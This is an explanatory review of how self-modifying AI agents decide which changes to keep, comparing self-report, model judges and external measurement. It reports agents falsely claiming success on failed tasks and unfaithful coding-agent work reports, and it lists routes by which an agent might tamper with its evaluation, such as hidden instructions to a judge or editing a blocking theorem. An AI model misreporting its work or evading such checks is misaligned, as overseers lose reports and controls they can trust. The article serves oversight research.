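# External measurement instead of self-report as feedback for AI systems that modify themselves

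## How a system that changes itself decides which changes to keep

A self-modifying AI system changes what determines its later behaviour: its instructions, its notes, the code around its model, or the model's weights (its numerical parameters). Most current examples are agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a file editor or a booking database. Engineers can make such changes by hand, reading the logs of failed runs and rewriting the prompt. Wang and Qi (2026) explain in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* that companies have begun to automate this work because agents fail often and repair by hand does not keep pace with the number of agents on one company's platform.

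An automatic repair can make a system worse, so the system needs a way to decide which changes to keep. One option is self-report, the system's own account of whether its work or its change succeeded. Another is external telemetry, in which a separate process measures behaviour or outcomes and records them in a place the system cannot write to. The choice matters more as changes accumulate, because each version the system keeps becomes the starting point for the next.

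### The loop

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of software built around an otherwise unmodified agent. Suppose, to use an example from Wang and Qi, that an airline's AI customer-service agent has been cancelling bookings without asking the customer first. Under this design, the repair would go roughly as follows.

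1. Notice the failure. A scoring service outside the agent rates each turn. It looks at how the scores move over many turns, because one low score in the middle of a long task may only mean that the work is unfinished. If the scores stall or drop, and a closer check confirms that something went wrong, the software stores the case and posts a notice.
2. Propose a change. The agent reads the notice and the log, then writes a rule: confirm before any cancellation.
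3. Apply it provisionally. The rule takes effect on trial. It has to, since a rule that is not in force changes nothing that anyone could measure.
4. Collect evidence. The software runs the agent again on recorded cases with the new rule in place, which is a replay. Some of these cases went wrong the first time. Others are protected cases, which the agent already handled well and which the rule must not make worse. Where replay is impossible, the software watches the next three sessions instead. That is much weaker evidence, because those sessions have no matched counterpart without the rule.
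5. Keep the rule or restore the old version. The process that decides this is the gate. If the rule passes, the software makes it permanent and records the case, the metric and the improvement that justified it.

Over 16 runs on three benchmarks, the agents in this experiment proposed 2,306 rules. The gate kept 1,244 and retired 1,062. The agents could write rules freely, but they had no access to the scoring service, the gate, the stored cases or the record of past decisions.

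*AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support assistant for users of high-performance computers, notes that self-improving systems differ mainly in what they modify and in who decides whether a change is acceptable. In that assistant, each change is first tested against a fixed set of expert answers, and human reviewers then make the final decision on anything that reaches users.

### What can change, and how people undo it

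*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts modifications by whether they change the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools, or the architecture that joins them. For checking and reversing a change, it helps to separate instructions from memory and to treat tools and architecture together as the program around the model.

Instructions are the easiest changes to read and undo. The airline rule is one line of text that anybody can read, and undoing it means restoring the old text. Tayebati and colleagues restrict their agents to text rules partly for this reason, and partly because the method then works with models whose weights are private.

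An agent's memory is also usually text, so a reader can inspect each entry. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, describe Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent writes reflections on its failed attempts and uses them in the next attempt. Reversing a change to memory is less certain, because an agent that overwrites an old note destroys the version one would want to restore. Park and Choi's own design therefore allows new log entries but forbids editing old ones.

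A patient programmer can also read changes to the surrounding program. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a coding agent that modified its own source code gave itself an editing tool that replaces a chosen string instead of a whole file. Version control can restore the old code, but an edit can break the agent completely. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) analysed a run of this system on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and found that only 49% of the attempts had yielded a working agent.

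Changes to a model's weights are hard to judge by inspection because nobody can read the numbers as a rule. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters edits its own weights. The surrounding framework compares the edited and unedited versions on 256 reserved problems, using two answers per problem and the same random seeds. The model then submits or withdraws the edit. Some of the submitted edits helped, the best by 6.6 percentage points on new problems. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that acts through a body tested edits to itself over a series of nights. It withdrew most of them, and on those nights it kept the weights from the last successful night.

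Whether a change can be reversed depends less on the kind of change than on whether somebody kept a copy of the earlier version. Wang and Qi tested this with prompt edits. When they restored the saved prompt, 95% of test tasks came out as they had before the edit, the same share as when they ran the original agent twice. They then hid the old prompt, to simulate losing it, and asked the optimiser to write edits to undo the change. With the three it produced, between 75% and 90% of tasks came out as before, compared with 98% for a simple rerun. They did not test changes to weights, but the same reasoning applies when somebody fine-tunes a model without saving the earlier version.

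While the edits in that study were live, they changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond ordinary run-to-run variation. Eighteen tasks went from fail to pass and twenty from pass to fail, so the average score barely moved and would not have revealed these changes. For a real airline, some of those outcomes would be refunds or cancelled seats, which even a perfect rollback of the prompt would not reverse. Replaying recorded cases instead of running a trial on live customers avoids most of this harm.

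### The true effect and the four outcomes

Call the version now in use the incumbent, *s*, and the changed version the candidate, *c*. Let *U* stand for real performance at the work people want done. The true effect of the change is then

*U(c) − U(s)*.

Nobody ever sees this number. To see it one would have to run both versions on every task they will ever meet. The gate sees a measured difference, *D*, which is the candidate's average score on some finite set of tasks minus the incumbent's. The two are related by

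*D = [U(c) − U(s)] + B + E*.

*E* is random error, which comes from the tasks that happened to be in the sample and the randomness in the model's answers. *B* is systematic error, which arises because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and a change may affect the two by different amounts. More runs shrink *E*, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number if the runs are independent, but they don't reduce *B*.

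*E* is easy to underestimate. Wang and Qi tested a null change, in which *c* and *s* were the same agent and the true effect was zero, and 8% of outcomes on 50 airline tasks still differed. A good rationale for a change is also only weak evidence that it will help. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models wrote prompts for themselves and judged the results. The self-written prompt beat the model's default behaviour in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

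A decision about a candidate can turn out in four ways.

| | True effect positive | True effect zero or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts the candidate | Right acceptance | False acceptance |
| Gate keeps the incumbent | False rejection: a missed improvement | Right rejection |

Keeping a change that has no effect counts as a false acceptance because the change usually still adds work. In the airline example, it would be one more rule for the agent to take into account and for a human to audit.

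It is hard for a gate to avoid both rejecting improvements and accepting bad changes. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy, since a gate that accepts everything never misses an improvement and one that rejects everything never lets in a bad change. A gate's overall accuracy can hide a failure to avoid both: if most proposals are good, a gate that approves all of them will look accurate. A false rejection leaves the system unchanged, and it may propose the same improvement again, but a harmful false acceptance replaces the current version with a worse one, and the next candidate only has to beat that worse version.

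### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a way to decide which changes to keep without measuring the difference they make. His Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher generates replacement programs and proofs about them until it proves what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem, which states that switching to the replacement now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. In the notation above, the machine changes itself only after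 proving that *U(c) > U(s)*. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search, so *U(s)* already accounts for every better replacement the machine might find later. Schmidhuber can therefore show that a proven switch is better than waiting for any alternative, and so is more than a greedy step.

As long as the axioms are true and consistent, a gate that requires proof of a change's value makes no false acceptances, at least in terms of expected utility. However, it also rejects some real improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must therefore pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove. A machine with limited resources must also pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove in time.

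Schmidhuber argued that the idea could still work in an uncertain world, because a machine given the axioms of probability theory can prove theorems about expected reward. A proof only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine that the machine uses constantly, it is obviously worth the moment it takes to install.

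The other axioms are harder to obtain. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, profiles a project at IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Schmidhuber wrote his paper, that gave three reasons to abandon proof. First, proofs rely on idealised assumptions that describe the real world inaccurately. Second, finding a non-trivial change with a provable benefit takes either tremendous foresight or an intractable search. Third, by Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. A machine about to hand over to a successor that acts on its own proofs would need that assurance for every P. Because it cannot have it, the project argued, such machines progressively lose trust in their future selves. In Schmidhuber's paper, by contrast, a proof of the target theorem already covers all the later changes that the present one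 sets up.

For agents built on language models, that dispute hardly needs settling, because the inaccurate assumptions are problem enough. Zhang and colleagues consider a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. A tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another, depending on the model's training and the task, and nobody has axioms about a trained model from which to prove whether the tool will help.

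Schmidhuber's group was already testing self-modifications before the Gödel machine. Its success-story algorithm periodically reviews a learner's changes to itself and undoes those that were not followed by a measured acceleration in reward. Schmidhuber considered this method much less powerful in theory than proof. Steunebrink's project also favoured small, reversible changes, to be kept or rejected in light of experience. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) traces this line of work forward to language-model agents that edit their own code and score the results on benchmarks. One of these, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by the performance of its descendants. Schmidhuber is among its creators, and The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* explains that the method changed because such proofs are nearly impossible to implement in practice.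 In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) keep the original gate on changes but require a statistical certificate instead of a proof.

Proof is still used for narrower claims. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent framework written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, with theorems about which logs and files each agent may read or write. None of these theorems is about whether a change helps. An agent with access to the framework's source code could also get a change accepted by editing the theorem that blocks it.

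### Three sources of evidence

A system that decides which changes to keep without using proofs has to rely on evidence. That evidence can come from self-report, external telemetry, or a model judge, which is a language model that reads a record of the work and decides whether it succeeded. In an experiment by Park and Choi, an agent edits a website to win more sign-ups, and a simulator of users counts them. Park and Choi name three properties that keep the agent from faking the count: the agent cannot write to it, an independent process produces it, and nobody could work it out from the transcript alone. Any source of evidence can be checked for these properties, which gives a way to tell the three kinds apart.

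| | Can the system write to it? | Does an independent process produce it? | Is the record alone enough to know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Yes | No | Yes, it is part of the record |
| Model judge | Not to the verdict, but it writes much of what the judge reads | Partly: a separate model, working from the system's text | Yes |
| External telemetry | No | Yes | Usually not |

Suppose the agent reports that its new page has raised sign-ups. A gate based on self-report uses only this report. A model judge can compare the report with the new page to assess whether the claim is plausible. The simulator doesn't use the report, and instead computes the number of sign-ups from properties of the page, such as its size, the number of steps to sign up and the length of the text.

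Unlike the first two questions, the third can be answered yes without indicating a defect. If success means that the tests pass or that a file exists, the record can show whether the change succeeded, and a judge that reads it may be enough. If success means that more people sign up, the evidence is outside the record, and a more capable judge reading the same record still won't have it.

The source of the evidence is also separate from who acts on it. In the weight-editing experiment, the framework measures the results, but the model decides whether to submit. In Tayebati and colleagues' system, the gate decides, but many of the scores it uses come from model judges. The agent cannot alter those scores, but it produces the logs that the judges read. If a deployment offers a direct signal of success, the gate uses that in preference to any judged score.

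## Why a system's own report is weak evidence that its change helped

A report that a change helped is a claim about the change's true effect, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers have mostly tested a much simpler claim, that one task is finished, and agents are often wrong even about that. For example, when an airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund, researchers can check the booking database to see whether it did.

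### False claims of success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls a run a false success when the agent says it has completed the task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. The larger of Advani's two collections holds 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, the benchmark compares the final state of the environment with the state the task called for, and 1,730 runs failed this check.

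To find out what the agents had told the customer in those runs, Advani searched the closing messages for two sets of phrases. A statement that a refund had gone through counted as a claim of success, and "I'm unable to" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

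This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. Advani treats the idea that this check keeps the rate down as a hypothesis, because telecoms was the only setting of its kind and supplied just 15 cases. The rate also varied widely by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

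Since most runs succeeded, false successes were only about 6% of all runs. A company using these agents would receive mostly true reports and have no easy way to identify the false ones.

Advani's second collection comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. The agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret its prose, and unit tests check the outcome. The agent wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which it gave a status. These runs used much older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the figure is a poor guide to how often today's agents report success after failing.

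Advani then tested whether model judges could catch the false successes by reading the record. The judges were scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. On tau2-bench, five judges with five different prompts scored at most 0.64, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score only when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification did not raise the best score. Although honest failures and false successes had all failed, the judges rated the honest failures as much more likely to have failed, which suggests that the judges were relying on the agent's tone.

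A much simpler detector, which counts words and word pairs in the record, did better. Advani trained it on runs the benchmark had already graded, and it scored 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. If a company had time to review 10% of its runs, the runs the detector picked would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, although half of the detector's picks would be false alarms. The detector also depends on the vocabulary of the tasks it was trained on. When trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, it scored at most about 0.69. The detector and the judges read the same kind of record, so the detector's advantage probably comes from training on outcomes measured by something other than the agent.

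Advani reports an even larger gap on AppWorld, 0.95 for the detector and 0.54 for the best judge, but that comparison is less convincing. Every run in it had failed, and the task was to separate agents that wrote "success" from agents that wrote "fail". A judge that correctly marked every run as a failure would score about 0.5. The status field also contains the distinction that the detector learned to make.

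An agent's report does not mislead judges in every setting. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a randomised test in which judges assessed code changes that 21 agents wrote for 100 software issues. The judges saw either the change alone, the change with the agent's final message, or the change with a message the same agent had written about another issue. The researchers had predicted that the agent's message would bias the verdicts, but the test did not support this. These judges could examine the code itself, whereas a judge reading a customer-service record sees little except what the agent and its tools wrote.

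The same problem appears in newer agents doing other kinds of work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. That figure includes reports that only got a number wrong about otherwise sound work. In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one of these cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The tests had passed, but the agent had pushed to the wrong repository, so the request it was meant to update had not changed.

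In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran web agents on 519 tasks, once normally and once with an added obstacle, such as a forged message saying that the site had saved a change. They scored each run by the final state of the website's server. With the obstacles, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Such rates would be unusual on an ordinary website, but a competent user could get around every obstacle, and people who tried a subset of the tasks passed 66% of them at the first attempt.

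*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on controlling simulated robot arms. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming it had completed the task, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own.

These percentages are easy to confuse, because some are shares of failures and others are shares of claims.

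| Study and agents | Failures that ended in a claim of success | Claims of success that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and shop agents | 45–48% | Not reported |
| Advani, AppWorld agents that sometimes write "fail" | 76% | 71% |
| Yin and colleagues, six web agents facing obstacles | 75% (a required change was missing) | 54–85% |
| Bai and colleagues, two robot agents | 71–82% | 22–26% |

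The robot agents claimed success in most of the attempts they failed, but most of their success claims were still true because they usually succeeded. A low share of false claims may therefore just mean that the agent is good at the task. It doesn't show that the agent's claims help distinguish success from failure.

### How much a claim should change one's mind

Bayes' rule separates the two. Start with the odds that a run succeeded, judged without the report. Then

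*odds after the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim | success) / P(claim | failure)*.

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the agent makes the claim when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

Advani left two AppWorld agent designs out of the 75.8% figure because they never reported failure. In all 2,602 runs where they wrote a status, it was "success". The probability of reporting success is then 1 whether the run succeeded or failed, so the likelihood ratio is also 1. An engineer who thought such a run had a 30% chance of having succeeded should still think 30% after reading "success".

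The same calculation works for the other two designs. They reported "success" 2,014 times, of which 1,425 were false and 589 true. They reported "fail" 454 times, always after a real failure. Among runs with a status, every successful run therefore reported success, but so did 75.8% of failed runs (1,425 of 1,879), which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.758, or about 1.3. Reading "success" raises the estimated chance that a run succeeded only from 24% (589 of 2,468) to 29% (589 of 2,014).

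The word "fail" was far more informative. In these runs no agent wrote it after succeeding, so it always meant that the run had failed. This suggests that an admission of failure is a good reason to stop or investigate, but that a system shouldn't go ahead just because it claims success.

Claims of completion from newer models aren't obviously more informative. The rates Bai and colleagues give imply that both robot agents claimed completion in practically every episode where they had achieved it. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2 for Claude Code and 1.4 for Codex. For Claude Code, a claim of completion should raise the estimated probability of success from 70% to 74%. The robot tasks are very different from AppWorld's, so the similar ratios may be partly a coincidence.

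If half of the changes a system proposes to itself help, and its reports on them are as informative as the AppWorld reports, a favourable report raises the chance that a change helps from 50% to about 57%. If a gate accepted every change with a favourable report, about 43% of the changes it accepted would not help. Reaching 95% confidence would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. Asking the system again does not solve this, because likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent, and a system with a mistaken belief will usually give the same answer twice.

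The likelihood ratio depends on the model and the kind of work, and it can't be inferred from the model's skill. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes in simulated houses and scored the state of the house separately from the final report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both reached the goal in about 40% of episodes. Doubao both reached the goal and reported correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, while InternVL did so in only 17.4%, often because it ran out of steps without reporting. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's reports therefore first has to check a sample of them against outside measurements.

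### Where the errors come from

**A system often can't observe the effect of its change.** Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it with the real program. Judging a change to itself is harder for an agent, because most of the effect will be on tasks it has not yet attempted. Even so, the agent in Park and Choi's website experiment called every one of its changes an improvement.

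In other cases the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. Bai and colleagues had a fresh model judge robot agents' claims using only the final camera images, which the agents had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model as the agent, but it did not see the history of the attempt. The agents had made most of these claims without looking at the scene again, so requiring a final check of the whole task could reduce such errors.

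Checking individual actions is less effective. When Bai and colleagues told the agents whether each grasp and placement had worked, the share of failed attempts in which the agents claimed completion fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. An agent can place every domino without dropping one and still leave them too far apart to knock each other over.

**Models favour work labelled as their own.** *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models rated identical outputs more favourably when the outputs were presented as their own earlier work than when they were attributed to another model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds a bias in the same direction in all ten judges it tested. Six of them both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly did the first, and GPT-5.5 mainly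 did the second.

Self-preference seems to depend more on the author's name than on the writing itself. In a separate analysis that controlled for confounders, most signs of self-preference disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. Hiding the author's name may therefore remove much of the bias when a separate judge does the scoring. Authorship is harder to hide from an agent reporting on a change it has just written, because the work is still in its context.

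**Training may reward confident endings.** If training rewards a model for saying that a task is done, the model can learn to say so whether or not it is true. Yang and colleagues cite two examples from earlier research. SALMON, an assistant trained on feedback from another model, began adding remarks that its answers were helpful or perfect, and its developers had to write a principle against this. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what software tools would return, inserted assurances of success into its predictions, and its scores from a model judge rose without any gain in accuracy.

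Some scorers rarely favor a response just because it is persuasive. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which a fixed persuasive response, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. The evidence for this cause is the least direct of the four. The examples show that training can produce unfounded claims of success, but nobody in these studies trained the same coding agent with and without the suspected reward to measure how much of its false reporting the reward caused.

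**A system identifies the failure it is repairing but misses what the repair breaks.** *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly edits the software around a coding agent. With each edit, the model predicts which of 89 command-line tasks will start passing and which are at risk of getting worse. The next round of tests checks these predictions.

| Prediction | Listed tasks that did change as predicted | Same figure for random guesses | Actual changes that the model had listed |
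|---|---|---|---|
| Will be fixed | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% |
| Will get worse | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% |

The model was about five times better than chance at predicting what it would fix, but only about twice as good as chance at predicting what it would break. It gave no warning for almost nine in ten of the regressions. These figures imply that a task without a warning had roughly a 5.3% chance of getting worse, compared with 5.6% for tasks in general, so the absence of a warning was almost no evidence that a task was safe.

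A plausible explanation is that the model studies particular failures before it writes an edit, so it has detailed evidence about those tasks but less reason to study the ones that already pass. The prompt edits in Wang and Qi's experiment broke about as many tasks as they repaired, so a truthful account of the repairs alone would have given the wrong impression of the overall effect.

### When a system's own report is useful

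Older research studied whether a model could improve an answer by reviewing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) found that models of that time generally could not do so on reasoning problems without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse. The paper also pointed out that some earlier successes had relied on an external signal, because the experiments used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

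That result is now mostly of historical interest as evidence of what models can do. Later in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train models that improved their own answers in mathematics and programming. The training relied on checking answers for correctness, so the outside measurement took place during training instead of at review. The robot experiment also shows that a current model can recognise many of its own errors when somebody shows it the evidence in a fresh context. The open problem for self-modifying systems is how to reliably judge changes whose effects the model has not observed, and better self-correction on a single problem only partly helps with that.

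A system can also report a probability instead of a bare "success". Its reports are calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% chance turn out to be true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models could be fairly well calibrated on questions in a suitable format. A calibrated probability is more useful to a gate than a yes or no, since the gate can run more tests on the doubtful changes. But answering a question is very different from completing a long task, and the web agents that Yin and colleagues tested showed little ability to tell their successful runs from their failed ones. Four of the six declared 99–100% of their runs finished. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% finished, yet more than half of those runs had also failed. Somebody must also compare a system's reports with measured outcomes to find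 out whether its probabilities are calibrated.

In December 2025, OpenAI published work that tried to reduce the incentive to overstate success. Its researchers trained a model to write a confession after its main answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a shortcut did not lower the reward for the main answer. OpenAI found that the confessions often revealed bad behaviour that the main answer had concealed, and that training made them modestly more honest.

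Confessions address deliberate or careless misreporting much better than ignorance. A model can confess to skipping a test if it knows it did, but a web agent that believed a forged message doesn't know anything went wrong, and neither does an agent that broke a task it never thought about. Confessions are probably most useful to a self-modifying system as extra warnings, for the same reason that "fail" was so informative in AppWorld.

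Self-report is also a good source of hypotheses. In the harness experiment, about a third of the tasks that the model expected to fix did start passing, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. Such predictions are too unreliable for accepting an edit, but they are a sensible basis for choosing which tasks to replay first. An agent's account can also speed up a diagnosis. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent said it had fixed some missing database tables, but the user found the same errors after a restart. When challenged, the agent examined its code again and discovered that its routine threw away every command because each one began with a comment. This second report was useful, but the agent produced it because the user had tested the first.

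### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People also find it hard to judge whether a change in how they work has helped. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR (2026) reports that the developers overestimated the tools' effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, so they believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

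The developers had done the work themselves and had no evident reason to mislead anyone, but they could not observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. A self-modifying agent lacks the same comparison when it has run only the new version of itself.

The slowdown may not apply to current tools. A follow-up that began in August 2025 covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others worked with several agents at once and found it difficult to record their time. METR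 thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

So developers who believe that AI makes them faster may well now be right. But they believed the same thing when the measurement indicated that AI slowed them down, so no one could have told from their belief alone when the effect changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

People's estimates of how much AI helps them are also doubtful. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought that AI had tripled their speed. The median estimate of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work, which METR considers closer to what matters, was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, and METR tentatively suggests that this is because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed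 at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more of the questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

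## The system, a second model and an outside measurement compared as judges

If a system's own judgment is a poor basis for keeping a change, the decision could instead be based on a second model's judgment or a measurement of the change's effects. Park and Choi compared all three in their signup website experiment by varying which one was used to decide whether to keep each of the agent's edits.

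Park and Choi got the idea from a real consumer web service that had run an agent in a loop for about six weeks. The loop judged its own progress and accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This was one uncontrolled case, so they built a simulated version they could repeat.

### How the experiment worked

The agent could change the landing page, the steps for signing up and the marketing text. In each of six rounds it proposed one edit, and a gate accepted or rejected it. Accepted edits went live. After a rejection, software restored the last accepted version and told the agent that its edit had failed. There were three gates, with three runs each:

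- The agent's own verdict. The gate accepted an edit if the agent had changed some files and explained why this would help. The agent always did, so this gate accepted everything.
- A second, stronger model. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, a comparison with the live version and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, to reject by default and to beware of decorative additions such as testimonials, which can make a page heavier without helping.
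- An outside measurement. The gate accepted an edit only if simulated signups rose.

The simulator combined the page's size, number of steps and length of text with whether it had a clear call to action (such as a signup button). From the weighted sum of these, *z*, it gave visitors a probability of signing up of

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*.

Within a run, the simulator used the same random draws for its visitors every round, so luck could not make a bad edit look good. The random error *E* in the earlier equation for the measured difference is therefore zero, and the measured difference is the true effect if the only goal is simulated signups. The simulator also recorded signups in the runs where it was not the gate, which let Park and Choi score the other two gates.

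To prevent tampering with the count, they ran the agent and the simulator in separate containers (isolated software environments), on networks with no route between them. The two shared only the folder with the website's files, which the simulator could read but not change.

To check that the isolation held, the researchers put a secret string on a server inside the simulator's network. Each run started only if three checks passed. First, a trusted program had to fetch the string, which proved that the server was working. The agent's container then had to fail to fetch it from the server's exact address, and fail to read the signup records through its own file system. Software also searched the agent's output and files for the string every round and never found it.

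These checks don't cover every route. Park and Choi point out that an agent might plant a misleading link in the shared folder, or hide instructions to the judge in a web page's text. Over a very long run, it might also work out the simulator's weights from the numbers it receives after each round.

### What each gate accepted

| | Agent's own verdict | Second model | Outside measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
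| Edits accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of accepted edits that did not help | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 by definition |
| Share of helpful edits rejected | 0 | 37.5% | 0 by definition |
| Mean signups at the start | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Highest mean signups reached | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Mean signups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The zeros in the last column are not evidence in the gate's favour, because its rule is to accept an edit only when signups rise. The experiment could show how often the other two gates went wrong.

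The second model rejected more edits than the agent did, but the edits it accepted were not much better than those it rejected. The reported rates correspond to accepting 5 of 8 helpful edits and 4 of 10 unhelpful ones. Its acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with exactly 1 for the agent's own verdict. With so few edits, even that small advantage is uncertain, because accepting nine of the 18 at random would do at least as well about a third of the time.

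The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that made signing up easier, but the banner made the page heavier, which reduced signups by 23. It accepted a short piece of social proof (evidence that other people use the product) above the signup button, and signups fell by 10. It rejected two rewrites, citing possible broken links, although they would have raised signups by 15 and 16. The judge had access to the page's weight and number of steps, but not to how strongly each affected the simulated visitors.

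One run in which the agent judged itself went as follows.

| Edit | Signups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting page | 33 |
| Remove two steps before signup | 47 |
| Add a headline about benefits and a clear call to action | 95 |
| Remove a verification step | 104 |
| Add social proof above the button | 98 |
| Put an email field on the landing page | 97 |
| Add a quotation from a named customer | 91 |

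The agent's claims of improvement were true at first, because the starting page had obvious faults and fixing them improved it. Once those faults were gone, the agent continued with standard marketing advice, which made the page slightly worse. In all three runs where the agent judged itself, the page got worse after an early peak. A short trial of self-judgement could easily have missed this decline, since the first edit under every gate was a real improvement.

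The measurement gate kept its gains because it restored the better page after each bad edit. In an early version of the setup, rejected edits stayed live, and final signups did not differ between the gates.

The ranking of the final scores is less certain than it appears in the table. The three runs with the measurement gate ended at 130, 117 and 92 signups, so the worst of them finished only one signup above the self-judged run just described.

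### Whether the numbers or the decision did the work

The measurement gate had an extra advantage because the agent saw how much signups had changed, as well as whether its edit had passed. The agent might have used those numbers to propose better edits. To test this, Park and Choi did three more runs in which the agent learned only whether the gate had accepted its edit.

Mean final signups were 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the full numbers. The share of unhelpful proposals was also similar, at 0.50 compared with 0.56. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the measurement to accept or reject proposals, not from showing it to the agent. This matters for security because the agent learns less about how the measurement works when the gate returns only accept or reject.

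Three runs are too few to rule out a modest effect of the numbers. Park and Choi report that the share of unhelpful proposals was 0.56 under all three original gates, but they contradict this in discussing the study's limits, where they write that the agent proposed fewer harmful edits when the measurement decided. Their published figures support the first statement.

### A task the judge could settle by reading

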